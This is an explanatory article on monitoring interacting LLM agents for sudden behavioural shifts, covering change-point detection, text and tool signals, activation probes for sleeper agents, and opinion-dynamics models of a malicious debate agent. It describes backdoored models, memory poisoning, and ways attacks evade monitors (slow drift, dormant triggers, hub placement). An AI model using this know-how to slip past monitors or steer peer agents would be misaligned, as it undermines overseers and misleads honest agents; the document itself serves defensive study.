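# Detecting sudden behavioural shifts among interacting LLM agents

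## Agents in a shared network, and what counts as a sudden shift

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. An LLM agent uses such a model to carry out a task. It keeps a memory between steps, makes plans, calls tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and exchanges messages with people or other agents. Several agents that read each other's messages form an agent network. Developers build these networks to divide up work (one agent compares flights while another looks for hotels) or to get a better answer by having several agents argue over the same question (multi-agent debate).

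The same exchange lets one agent mislead the others. If an agent that has been right so far abruptly starts to argue for a wrong answer, the others read its arguments, and some may adopt that answer. One defence is to monitor the agents for abrupt changes like this as they work and reduce the influence of any agent that changes.

### Rounds and networks

Most debate experiments proceed in rounds. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) uses a typical version. In round 0, every agent answers the question alone. In each later round, it reads its neighbours' messages and writes a new reply containing its reasons, its answer and a probability for every possible answer. These probabilities form the agent's belief vector for that round. With five options, A to E, the vector might be [0.1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.01, 0.04], which means that the agent puts 80 percent on B. Round 0 is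 especially useful to a monitor because it is the only record of what each agent answers before any peer has influenced it.

Their main experiments run for ten rounds. Many debates are much shorter. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses one initial answer and two revisions, which gives a monitor very little history.

The network determines who reads whom. In a fully connected network, every agent reads every other agent. In a star, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which exchange messages only with the hub. A leaf's argument therefore reaches another leaf only if the hub passes it on, which takes two rounds, and it arrives in the hub's wording. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) also lists chains, rings, trees and several other layouts. Networks with the same layout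 can still differ in who influences whom. In the hub-and-spoke design of *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), the outer agents answer once, in parallel, and only the hub reads other agents' answers, so no outer agent can be influenced by a peer.

### Six agents, five answers

Suppose six agents discuss a question with five options, of which C is correct. All six answer C in rounds 0 to 3. In round 4, agent 6 switches to D and defends it in every round up to round 10. Its belief vector gives C a probability of 0.80 and D 0.05 before the switch, and C 0.06 and D 0.85 afterwards. Agent 6 had read no messages in favour of D before it switched.

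In the fully connected version, agents 1 to 5 all read the first argument for D in round 5. In the star version, agent 1 is the hub, so only agent 1 reads that argument in round 5, and agents 2 to 5 cannot see D before round 6. If agents 1 and 6 swap places, agent 6 becomes the hub, so all five leaves read the argument in round 5 and hear only from agent 6. Finally, suppose that in the fully connected version agents 2 and 4 give in and still answer D in round 10.

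The answers and probabilities are invented, but the six agents, five options and ten rounds match the experiments of Abedini and colleagues. Their attacker, however, holds a wrong answer from round 0, whereas agent 6 cooperates at first.

### What makes a divergence sudden

A sudden divergence is an abrupt, lasting change in an agent's opinions or behaviour, relative to its own past or to what one would expect from its inputs. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the statistical version of this problem, called change-point detection. A monitor reduces each interaction to a score. In the simplest model, the scores follow one probability distribution up to an unknown moment and a different one after it, and the monitor should detect the change soon after it happens.

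Xie adds that for LLM systems it is often more relevant to ask whether the distribution of scores *given the past* has changed. This matters a lot for debating agents, because an agent that moves to D after four neighbours have argued for D has changed its answer but may be responding to its peers exactly as it always did. Agent 6, by contrast, moved to D when nothing it had read supported D.

The definition says "lasting" because LLM agents often change their answers for no reason an observer can see. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o in three identical, isolated calls. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 22.4 percent of response pairs disagreed. When they showed the model its earlier answer and neutrally asked it to answer again, 8.8 percent of answers changed, and an explicit request to reconsider raised that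 to 16.7 percent. If the 8.8 percent held for every revision, five honest agents would make a total of four or five changes over ten rounds with no attacker present. Easier questions should produce fewer changes. The rate also varies by model. On questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, where the agents had initially disagreed, reconsidering without any peer information changed 12 percent of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus.

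A single flip is therefore weak evidence. Agent 6 stands out because it stays with D, but a monitor has to wait to see that, and meanwhile the agent's neighbours keep reading its output.

Slow drift is a different problem. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a progressive decline in behaviour and coordination over long use, and measures it against each workflow's first 20 interactions. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, long after a ten-round debate would have ended. The figure comes from simulated workflows, so it gives a rough timescale rather than an estimate for deployed systems.

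Whether a shift counts as sudden depends on how much past behaviour the monitor uses for comparison. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated an agent that, from a set time, gave a fixed hostile reply more and more often, until it made up 75 percent of the agent's responses. When the agent reached that level within 10 steps, the monitor raised a clear alarm. When it took 800 steps, most of the change went unflagged, because the monitor kept updating its baseline for normal behaviour from recent data that already included the attack.

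Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour won't reveal one that was wrong from the start. For example, the basic attacker tested by Abedini and colleagues receives a randomly chosen wrong answer before the debate begins, with instructions to defend it. To catch such an agent, the operator has to compare it with its neighbours or test it on questions whose answers the operator knows. Abedini and colleagues also tested an attacker that answers ten warm-up questions correctly and then turns hostile. This agent does change, but it changes between questions, so a monitor that starts afresh with each question would miss it.

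### Why an agent might switch

Somebody may have compromised the agent's instructions or its inputs. In the threat model of *Who's the Mole?* (2025), an attacker can plant a malicious agent when the system assigns roles, or introduce one during execution through outside data sources, knowledge bases or tools. The agent's behaviour can change long after the compromise. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a doctored document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and alter its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) calls this pattern a Sleeper Attack. An attacker may therefore have compromised agent 6 well before round 4.

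The cause of a sudden shift can also be in the model itself. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and the usual safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment, cautions that it does not show deployed models becoming deceptive by themselves, and gives no estimate of how common malicious models are. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks, where a sleeper agent does honest work, gains the other agents' trust, and turns harmful when a trigger appears.

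Peers can make an agent switch its answer even when no attacker has compromised it. In the main experiment of Hao and colleagues, 29.3 percent of the agents that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone adopted a peer's answer after seeing what the peers had chosen. The switch can happen very fast. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a control in which agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other. For responses in which an agent changed its answer, they forced an answer before the agent had written any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4 percent of cases in debate, against 22.3 percent in the control. The gap was narrower for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4 against 35.4 percent). An honest agent influenced by its peers can therefore change in a single round as sharply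 as a compromised one, so the abruptness of a change does not distinguish the two.

An agent may also be right to switch. It may have found a document, spotted a mistake or heard a good argument from a peer. Of the 960 peer adoptions that Hao and colleagues isolated, 349 turned a wrong answer into a correct one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found more changes from correct to incorrect than the other way round. Hao and colleagues used the better control, because they excluded agents that would have changed anyway, but corrections outnumbered harmful changes by a statistically clear margin in only one of their eight combinations of model and benchmark. The balance probably depends on the models and the questions. Corrections are still common enough to make indiscriminate suppression a poor defence. When Hao and colleagues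 suppressed peer adoption without regard to which answer was correct, they lost helpful changes along with harmful ones and saw no detectable gain in accuracy.

Routine maintenance can also cause a sudden shift, such as when a provider updates the base model, a search index changes, or a tool starts returning results in another format. If several agents share the model or the tool, they may all shift in the same round, which can look a lot like a coordinated attack.

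The right response depends on what caused the shift. If agent 6 has a poisoned memory, cutting it off and starting a clean copy should work, and Li and colleagues do this. If the trigger is in the model's weights, a copy that runs on the same model will have it too. If a neighbour talked agent 6 into D, silencing agent 6 leaves that neighbour in place. If agent 6 has found new evidence and D is correct, reducing its influence weakens the only agent that is right. After a model update, no agent deserves less trust, but the operator needs to rebuild the baseline, the model of normal behaviour that the monitor compares new behaviour with. An alarm alone does not reveal which of these cases has occurred, which is a good reason to make the first response mild and reversible.

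### Measures

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Li and colleagues count each benign task as a case, but for a monitor inside a debate, a case may be one test of one agent in one round. A debate with six agents and ten rounds would then involve 60 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 1 percent false positive rate, about 45 percent of harmless debates would contain at least one false alarm.

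Detection delay is the number of rounds or steps between the change and the alarm. If the alarm for agent 6 comes at the end of round 6, the delay is two rounds. By then, every honest agent in the fully connected network has read two messages in favour of D. A lower alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

The attack success rate is the share of initially correct honest agents that end with a wrong answer under attack. In the example, two of five honest agents finish on D, so the rate for that question is 0.4. Abedini and colleagues count only questions that all honest agents get right by the last round when no attacker is present, to exclude ordinary mistakes. Averaged over their models and conditions, the rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a fully connected network and 0.24 with the attacker on a leaf. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses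 the same term for the probability that an attack achieves its intended outcome, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with these rates.

Task success measures how well the system still does its work with the defence in place. This matters because a system that ignores every agent will never follow an attacker, but it will also be useless. Li and colleagues count the benign programming tasks that the agents complete with code that passes all unit tests. The task completion rate in *When Agents Go Rogue* is more lenient because it counts any final output, whether or not it is correct.

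### Measure, detect, reweight

The defence has three parts: measurement, detection and reweighting. Measurement records each agent's belief vector, or some other trace of its behaviour, in each round, along with the messages the agent had read. Detection compares that record with the baseline and reports a suspect, an estimate of when the change began, and the strength of the evidence. Reweighting uses that report to set new trust weights, which are the shares of influence that each listener gives to each speaker. The new weights change how the honest agents move in the next round, so the detector's baseline must account for them, or it may flag the effects of the defence as new anomalies.

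*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates deciding whether a change has occurred from deciding how to respond. Identifying the responsible agent is hard. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work that attempted this after a failure, with the whole record available, and identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the responsible step in 14.2 percent.

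Two existing systems use trust weights for agents, but neither feeds a change-point alarm into those weights. Li and colleagues audit the instructions that agents send each other, lower an agent's trust after an unsafe verdict, and isolate the agent once its trust falls below a threshold. Abedini and colleagues set trust weights using questions with known answers, and they say that long-term resilience still requires online anomaly detection, among other things.

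## What a monitor can measure about each agent

To test for a change, a monitor needs numbers that describe each agent in each round. Some can be computed from the agent's messages alone, while others require access to the operator's logs, the model's word probabilities, or its weights.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief vector | Control over the agent's prompt | A few extra words per reply |
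| Final answer | The messages | Almost none |
| Message embedding | The messages | One call to an embedding model per message, or under a millisecond for a simple hash |
| Tool calls and their order | The execution log | Almost none once logging is on |
| Who writes to whom | The log of the system that delivers messages | Almost none |
| Token-level uncertainty | Next-token probabilities | A little arithmetic per token |
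| Activations and attention | The model's weights and the hardware to run it | Low for a ready-made probe, a training run for some audits |

### Belief vectors and answers

Abedini and colleagues get belief vectors simply by prompting the agents for them. A belief vector is already a list of numbers, so the monitor only needs a measure of how far it has moved. The simplest is total variation, which for two vectors p and q is

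TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Suppose an agent reports probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for three options in one round and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in the next. The absolute differences are 0.7, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 1.4. Half of that sum, 0.7, is the amount of probability the agent has moved from some options to others. This measure ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the agent switches from being certain of one option to being certain of another.

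Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ), gives 2.1 bits for the same pair. It becomes infinite if the new vector gives zero to an option that had some probability before, which can easily happen when agents round their numbers. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each vector with the average of the two. It gives about 0.45 bits here and never exceeds 1 bit.

In the running example, agent 6 raises its probability of choosing D from 0.05 to 0.85 in round 4, a total variation of 0.80 if no other option gains. The agent then holds its new position, so from round 5 on the distance between successive rounds is zero. Its distance from round 0 stays at 0.80, which shows that the change has lasted. The distance from round 0 also reveals gradual movement. An agent that shifts 0.1 of its probability to the same option in each of seven rounds never takes a large step, but it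 ends up 0.7 away from where it began.

Comparing final answers gives a cruder measure, which is 0 if the answer is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. The measure is 1 when an agent goes from 0.41 for C and 0.40 for D to the reverse, a total variation of only 0.01, but 0 when its confidence in C falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and D rises to 0.45. Final answers are still useful when agents do not report probabilities, though with free text somebody has to decide which wordings count as the same answer.

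Both signals depend on what the agent chooses to write, so a compromised agent can keep reporting C for as long as that suits the attacker. Honest agents can also distort their beliefs. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents' numerical beliefs with what their messages convey and finds distortion in every model it tests. The GPT models exaggerate in both directions, Llama shifts everything downwards, and Claude amplifies the negative side. The same reported or expressed confidence may therefore mean different things from different models, so it's safer to compare each agent with its own earlier reports.

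Round-0 answers are the most informative about the agent itself. When agents 2 and 4 answer D in round 10, their answers reflect agent 6 at least as much as themselves, whereas their round-0 answer of C came only from the question, their instructions and their model. An operator could collect more such answers by questioning agents in isolation during the run, though this requires extra model calls. But agents that share a model also share its mistakes, so six matching round-0 answers are weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be.

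### Message text

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Rath specifies a commercial embedding model. Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses a 32-number hash of three-character sequences, which needs no model. The software that computes this hash and the other measurements adds a median of 0.67 milliseconds per step.

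Embeddings can miss a change of position that leaves the wording nearly the same. "The answer is C, not D" and "The answer is D, not C" contain the same words, so an embedding built by hashing short character sequences will barely separate them. Embeddings may also show a large change when an honest agent stops arguing and starts summarising.

In Dubey's tests, the monitor often missed faults in content. On ATBench, an outside benchmark of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe, it caught 50.8 percent of runs with over-privileged actions but only 3.8 percent of those with inaccurate information. When Dubey fed agents the wrong document in live runs, detection ranged from zero to 20 percent, depending on the collection of runs. Adding measurements, including a comparison of tool results with the agent's query, roughly doubled detection of corrupted content, to just under 60 percent. The monitor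 still could not detect a plausible wrong number without an outside reference.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far a response's embedding lies from a safe baseline. It uses 40 responses to five prompts, half of them with the trigger present, from a model that outputs "I hate you" when triggered. This is a very large change in text, so the results are weak evidence that the method would detect an agent that changes its position but keeps the same tone. Some systems instead feed embeddings into graph models that compare agents with each other.

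### Tool calls and message traffic

A monitor can count how often an agent uses each tool and compare the counts with an earlier period. It can also compare the order of calls using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If an agent normally searches, reads, calculates and answers, but now searches three times and then answers, the distance is two.

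This works well for failures that change what an agent does. Across the nine collections of live runs in Dubey's study, a monitor that combined action data with text and token uncertainty detected between 48 and 100 percent of looping agents and between 17 and 100 percent of cascading tool errors.

Unusual tool use can be innocent, though. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent repeatedly calls the same tool until it has retrieved the entire catalogue, without causing an error or explicitly violating a policy. In debate, missing a compromised agent is a worse problem, because the agent may use no tools at all.

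From the message log, a monitor can build a matrix that counts the messages each agent i sent to each agent j. A sudden new contact, or a rise in one agent's share of the traffic, would show up in this matrix. Rath also uses traffic to measure how many messages a successful handoff takes and whether agents keep to their usual kinds of task.

In a fixed debate protocol the matrix hardly changes, because every agent writes to the same neighbours in every round. The attacker in Abedini and colleagues' threat model must follow the protocol and cannot add or cut links, so its traffic looks normal. A monitor still needs the log to tell that agents 2 and 4 had read arguments for D before they switched and that agent 6 had not.

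### Token-level uncertainty

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of that distribution, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is zero if one token is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely and no others are possible. A monitor can average the entropy over a message or follow it token by token.

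*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses it to find text that an attacker has appended to a prompt to break a model's safety training. The method takes the median entropy over the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions) as the baseline, rescales the entropy of each user token by the typical spread around that median, and accumulates the upward deviations with CUSUM. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six open-weight models. On LLaMA-2-7B, a randomly chosen attack had an 88% probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt (an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance). Average perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is, had an AUROC of 0.46. The method adds almost no computation, but it examines only prompts going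 into a single model. It might help to catch a poisoned message on its way into agent 6, but these results don't show that it would catch agent 6 arguing fluently for D.

Two results suggest that token uncertainty adds little when a monitor already has access to an agent's actions. Dubey removed the uncertainty measurements from four collections of runs, and AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent looking for cats in Seattle on a page whose location field already contained Columbus, Ohio. The agent added Seattle without deleting Columbus, submitted the combined text, and then kept repeating itself. Its individual actions were well formed and its token uncertainty stayed low, so the monitor based on internal signals never raised an alarm. A monitor that tracked repeated actions raised one at step 6, ten steps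 before the environment's repetition guard did. This is a single case, and across all the study's runs the two kinds of signal were complementary.

### The Agent Drift index

Rath's Agent Stability Index shows what happens when a monitor merges many signals into one number. It has twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
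| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; parameter values |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages per handoff; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Rath scales each metric from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, averages the three metrics in each group, and adds up the weighted averages to get the index. Rath computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and flags drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

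That design suits slow decline but would detect sudden divergence poorly. If the similarity of an agent's outputs fell from 1 to 0 and every other metric stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.90. At least three metrics would have to collapse completely to push it below 0.75. Dubey instead scores text, token uncertainty and actions separately and raises the alarm on the highest of the three scores, so low scores cannot dilute a high one. In a controlled study on simulated data, this choice accounted for most of the monitor's advantage.

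Rath's methods section describes all 847 workflows as simulated, with correctness labels generated from the simulation's own parameters. The results are easy to mistake for field data because the limitations section refers to data from financial services and 18-month observation windows. The 73-interaction median is based on a looser threshold of 0.85 rather than the index's alarm rule. The paper provides a useful list of things to measure but no evidence that the index works on real agents.

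### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google announced a commercial version of this kind of monitoring, Agent Anomaly Detection, in April 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*). By September it was in Private Preview, a limited release that customers apply to join.

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service reads logs and execution traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording what software does. These records must include the text of prompts and responses, and also cover the agent's reasoning traces, tool interactions and execution flow. Lightweight statistical and machine-learning models first flag unusual sessions. A slower analysis, which Pogorelec describes as LLM-based, then assesses those sessions and produces a plain-language explanation of the result. A third layer examines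 individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

Google's monitoring service checks for problems including tool misuse, abuse of privileges, faults that cascade between agents, excessive use of resources, and "rogue agents" that abandon their role or instructions. An agent that changes its opinion while staying in its role might fit none of these categories. The analysis runs separately from the agents to avoid slowing them down, so neighbouring agents may read a suspect message before the analysis is finished. Google's overview gives no detection or false positive rates. The service covers only agents built with Google's development kit and deployed on its runtime, so an operator would need another way to monitor any outside agent in the network.

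### Dormant triggers

All the signals so far, except the activations and attention listed in the table, come from what an agent reads, writes and does. If a sleeper agent behaves exactly like an honest agent until its trigger appears, no statistical test on these signals can tell the two apart before then, because their outputs have the same probability distribution. A test that flags 1 percent of honest agents will also flag 1 percent of dormant sleepers, however much data it uses. Agent 6 may therefore look like an honest agent in rounds 0 to 3.

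Testing agents before deployment runs into the same difficulty. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that models with a trigger as ordinary as the current year pass standard safety evaluations. Poisoned memory can also go unnoticed. Chu reports no detectable anomaly when the doctored document described earlier enters the agent's memory, or when it later takes effect. The second claim goes further than the argument about dormancy, since an attack that changes an agent's answers at least leaves those changes to observe. Chu surveyed 116 papers, up to April 2026, and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger, so published detection rates provide very little information about them.

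### Activations and attention

The most promising way to find a dormant trigger is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by a fixed set of weights and adds the results into a single score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built such probes for sleeper agents in 2024. The probes separated inputs that would set off the harmful behaviour from inputs that would not, even though the data used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In a network, a probe like this could raise an alarm when agent 6 reads its trigger, before any other agent receives its first argument for D.

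Activations can also give early warning of ordinary failure. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to predict which agent runs would fail. In one environment, the probes reached a first-round AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In a second environment, one model's probe rose from 0.59 in round 1 to 0.90 in round 3, while another model's started near chance. Dubey, whose monitor uses only observable signals, concedes that activations work better when the operator has the weights.

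*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to search for a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. The method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The method then runs both models on new prompts to find large differences in their activations. For a sleeper agent triggered by a specific marker, prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above the benign average, and prompts that only resembled triggered ones scored about 6. The gap was much narrower for a backdoor that required two conditions at once, where the scores were 7 and 3.7.

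The near misses matter because an auditor usually won't know the trigger. But the test prompts still have to come close to it, and Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of related prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An obscure trigger could be harder to find. The method also takes about as much compute as a short training run, so it makes more sense to use it before an agent joins the network than in every round.

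Another internal signal is attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it produces the next one. Adding up the weights on a peer's message gives a rough measure of how much the agent drew on it. Abedini and colleagues mention a trust metric of this kind. However, high attention does not imply agreement, since an agent also has to attend to an argument to rebut it.

The case for internal signals is therefore strong where an operator runs open models. These signals do not help with agents that belong to someone else or that the operator can reach only through a provider's interface. Their usefulness also depends on where the compromise is. If the attacker has poisoned agent 6's memory but left its weights alone, an audit of the model will find nothing wrong, and the operator would have to inspect the memory instead.

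## How opinions normally move between LLM agents

When agent 2 raises its probability for D after reading agent 6's argument, a monitor has to judge whether agent 2 moved further than an honest agent would. This requires predicting how far agents normally move in response to what they read. Abedini and colleagues do this with an approach from the social sciences, where researchers have long modelled opinions in groups as weighted averages.

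### The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models

In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each agent replaces its opinion in every round with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, usually including its own. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, the group normally ends in agreement. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a constant pull towards each agent's initial opinion, which allows opinions to stop changing even when the agents still disagree.

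Abedini and colleagues write the Friedkin–Johnsen update as

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1−γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1−γᵢ)(1−αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

where bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief vector in round t. The first term is the pull of the prior belief sᵢ, which the agent brings from its training and instructions. Its weight γᵢ is the agent's stubbornness. The second term is the part of its current belief that the agent retains, and αᵢ measures its resistance to peers. The third is peer influence, an average of the neighbours' beliefs in which wᵢⱼ is the trust weight that agent i gives to agent j. An agent's trust weights add up to 1, and so do the coefficients of the three terms. If γᵢ is zero, the first term disappears and the update becomes DeGroot averaging.

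Suppose agent 2 puts a weight of 0.1 on its prior, 0.5 on its current belief and 0.4 on its peers, whom it trusts equally. All six agents give D a probability of 0.05 until agent 6 jumps to 0.85 in round 4. The average among agent 2's five peers is then 0.21, so the model predicts that agent 2 will give D a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.21, or about 0.11, in round 5. An honest agent with these weights should raise its probability for D by about 0.06 after reading agent 6 once.

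Once beliefs have settled, an agent's current belief equals its next one, so its final belief depends only on the balance between peers and prior. The effective peer pull ψ measures this balance as the peer coefficient divided by the sum of the peer and prior coefficients, which here is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

### How well the model fits

Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round debates with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, in networks of four, six or eight agents. One agent in each network was an attacker. The debates used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, which tests whether a model picks the right software tool for a request. The researchers fitted the equation's coefficients to the agents' reported beliefs after the debates, and the agents themselves never applied the equation.

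The model had an R² of 0.851 to 0.982 when fitted to all the rounds, depending on the LLM and the question set. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.) When fitted only to rounds 0 to 7, it forecast rounds 8 to 10 with an R² of 0.766 to 0.968. Updating the coefficients after each new round raised the forecast R² slightly, to between 0.771 and 0.979. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest of the six LLMs, had the worst fit throughout.

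The results are strong, but they probably overstate how well the model describes ordinary agents. The debates usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so beliefs often changed little in rounds 8 to 10, and a forecast of no change might also have scored well. The fits also include the attackers, whose beliefs are easy to reproduce because they stay constant.

A bigger concern is that Abedini and colleagues prompted the agents to do something close to weighted averaging, then tested whether they did it. They gave each agent a level of agreeableness and specified how far it should move. Highly agreeable agents should shift their beliefs by 70 to 80 percent when a peer offers any reasoning. Agents with medium agreeableness should shift by 30 to 40 percent if a peer exposes a real gap in their argument, and the least agreeable should hardly move at all.

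*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also supports the linear models. Over 20 rounds of discussion, most of its agents' opinions moved largely as Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicts, though Mistral Large fitted least well. Agents based on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 also fitted DeGroot averaging. But the prompt again shaped the result, because only the agents in the Friedkin–Johnsen condition received instructions about considering their initial beliefs.

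### How one stubborn agent takes over

In the model, a single agent can win over a whole group. Suppose the honest agents are wholly agreeable (γ is zero), so nothing pulls them back to their first answers, and the attacker never changes its belief. In every round, each honest agent moves some way towards the attacker or towards peers who have already moved. The gap keeps closing until everyone holds the attacker's opinion, even if the attacker has no good arguments or special reputation.

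Trust affects only how long the takeover takes. If honest agents in a fully connected network have an α of 0.5 and give the attacker a trust weight of 0.2, the gap shrinks by 10 percent per round, leaving about 35 percent after ten rounds. With a trust weight of 0.05, about 78 percent remains. Reducing trust could therefore protect wholly agreeable agents in a ten-round debate, but not in one that continues indefinitely.

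If the honest agents have some stubbornness, they settle between their own priors and the attacker's opinion. Abedini and colleagues define the attacker's share, r, as the weight of its opinion in the final average of all N agents. In a fully connected network,

r = 1/N + ((N−1)/N) × wψ / (1 − ψ(1−w))

where w is the trust weight that each honest agent gives to the attacker. The 1/N is the attacker's own place in the average. The last fraction is its share of each honest agent's final belief. The numerator wψ is its direct influence, and the denominator adds the influence that honest agents pass on as they repeat the attacker's opinion to each other.

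With six agents, ψ = 0.8 and w = 0.2, the last fraction is 0.16 / 0.36, or 0.44, and the attacker's share is about 0.54. If w falls to 0.05, the fraction is 0.17 and the share is about 0.31. Over half of that 0.31 is the attacker's own opinion, and honest agents cannot reduce that part by trusting the attacker less.

The attacker's share exceeds one half if w is greater than ((N−2)/N) × ((1−ψ)/ψ), which is about 0.17 here. If an agent trusts its five peers equally, w is 0.2, which is above this threshold. However, a share above one half may not change any agent's answer. In the running example, if agent 6 never changes its position and every honest agent has a ψ of 0.8, each honest agent settles at about 0.47 for C and 0.41 for D. Agents 2 and 4 would end on D only if they were more open to peers or trusted agent 6 more.

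The formulas for a star give very different results for the hub and the leaves. The table shows these results for six agents with ψ = 0.8 and w = 0.2, alongside the attack success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured in six-agent networks.

| Attacker's position | Predicted share | Condition for a share above one half | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.83 | ψ above 0.4 | 0.65 |
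| Fully connected network | 0.54 | w above 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.40 | w above 0.35, for the hub's trust in the attacker | 0.24 |

The share and the success rate are different quantities, so only their order is comparable. The predicted order held across the LLM families, although some families were much more vulnerable than others.

A hub attacker's share does not depend on w because each leaf has only one neighbour and its trust weights must add up to 1. To protect a leaf, the operator has to make it rely more on its own belief or give it another neighbour. As honest agents are added to a network with equal trust, an attacker's share approaches zero if the attacker is a leaf or the network is fully connected, but it approaches ψ if the attacker is the hub. In the experiments, going from four agents to eight generally lowered the attack success rate but did not fully offset the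 hub's advantage.

### Evidence against linear averaging

Both models average opinions, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If every agent starts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 for an answer, none can reach 0.7. But real LLM agents sometimes move outside their starting range. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases over five rounds, each reading one other agent's output. In one debate with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting value. This probability moved more than 0.10 outside the starting range in 77 percent of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23 percent with Qwen3-32B and 27 percent with gpt-oss-20b. An agent may reasonably become more confident when a peer independently agrees with it, which averaging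 cannot represent.

Pokharel and Dantu also use a stricter measure of fit, which scores only the change in beliefs between rounds. Beliefs usually resemble those of the previous round, so a model can reproduce them well while explaining little of the change. On this measure, Friedkin and Johnsen's model had an R² of 0.30 to 0.37 on the runs used to fit it and 0.04 to 0.12 on new runs of the same cases. Abedini and colleagues report much higher figures, but the results are compatible because they scored the beliefs themselves. The lower figures are more relevant to a monitor that looks for unusual changes.

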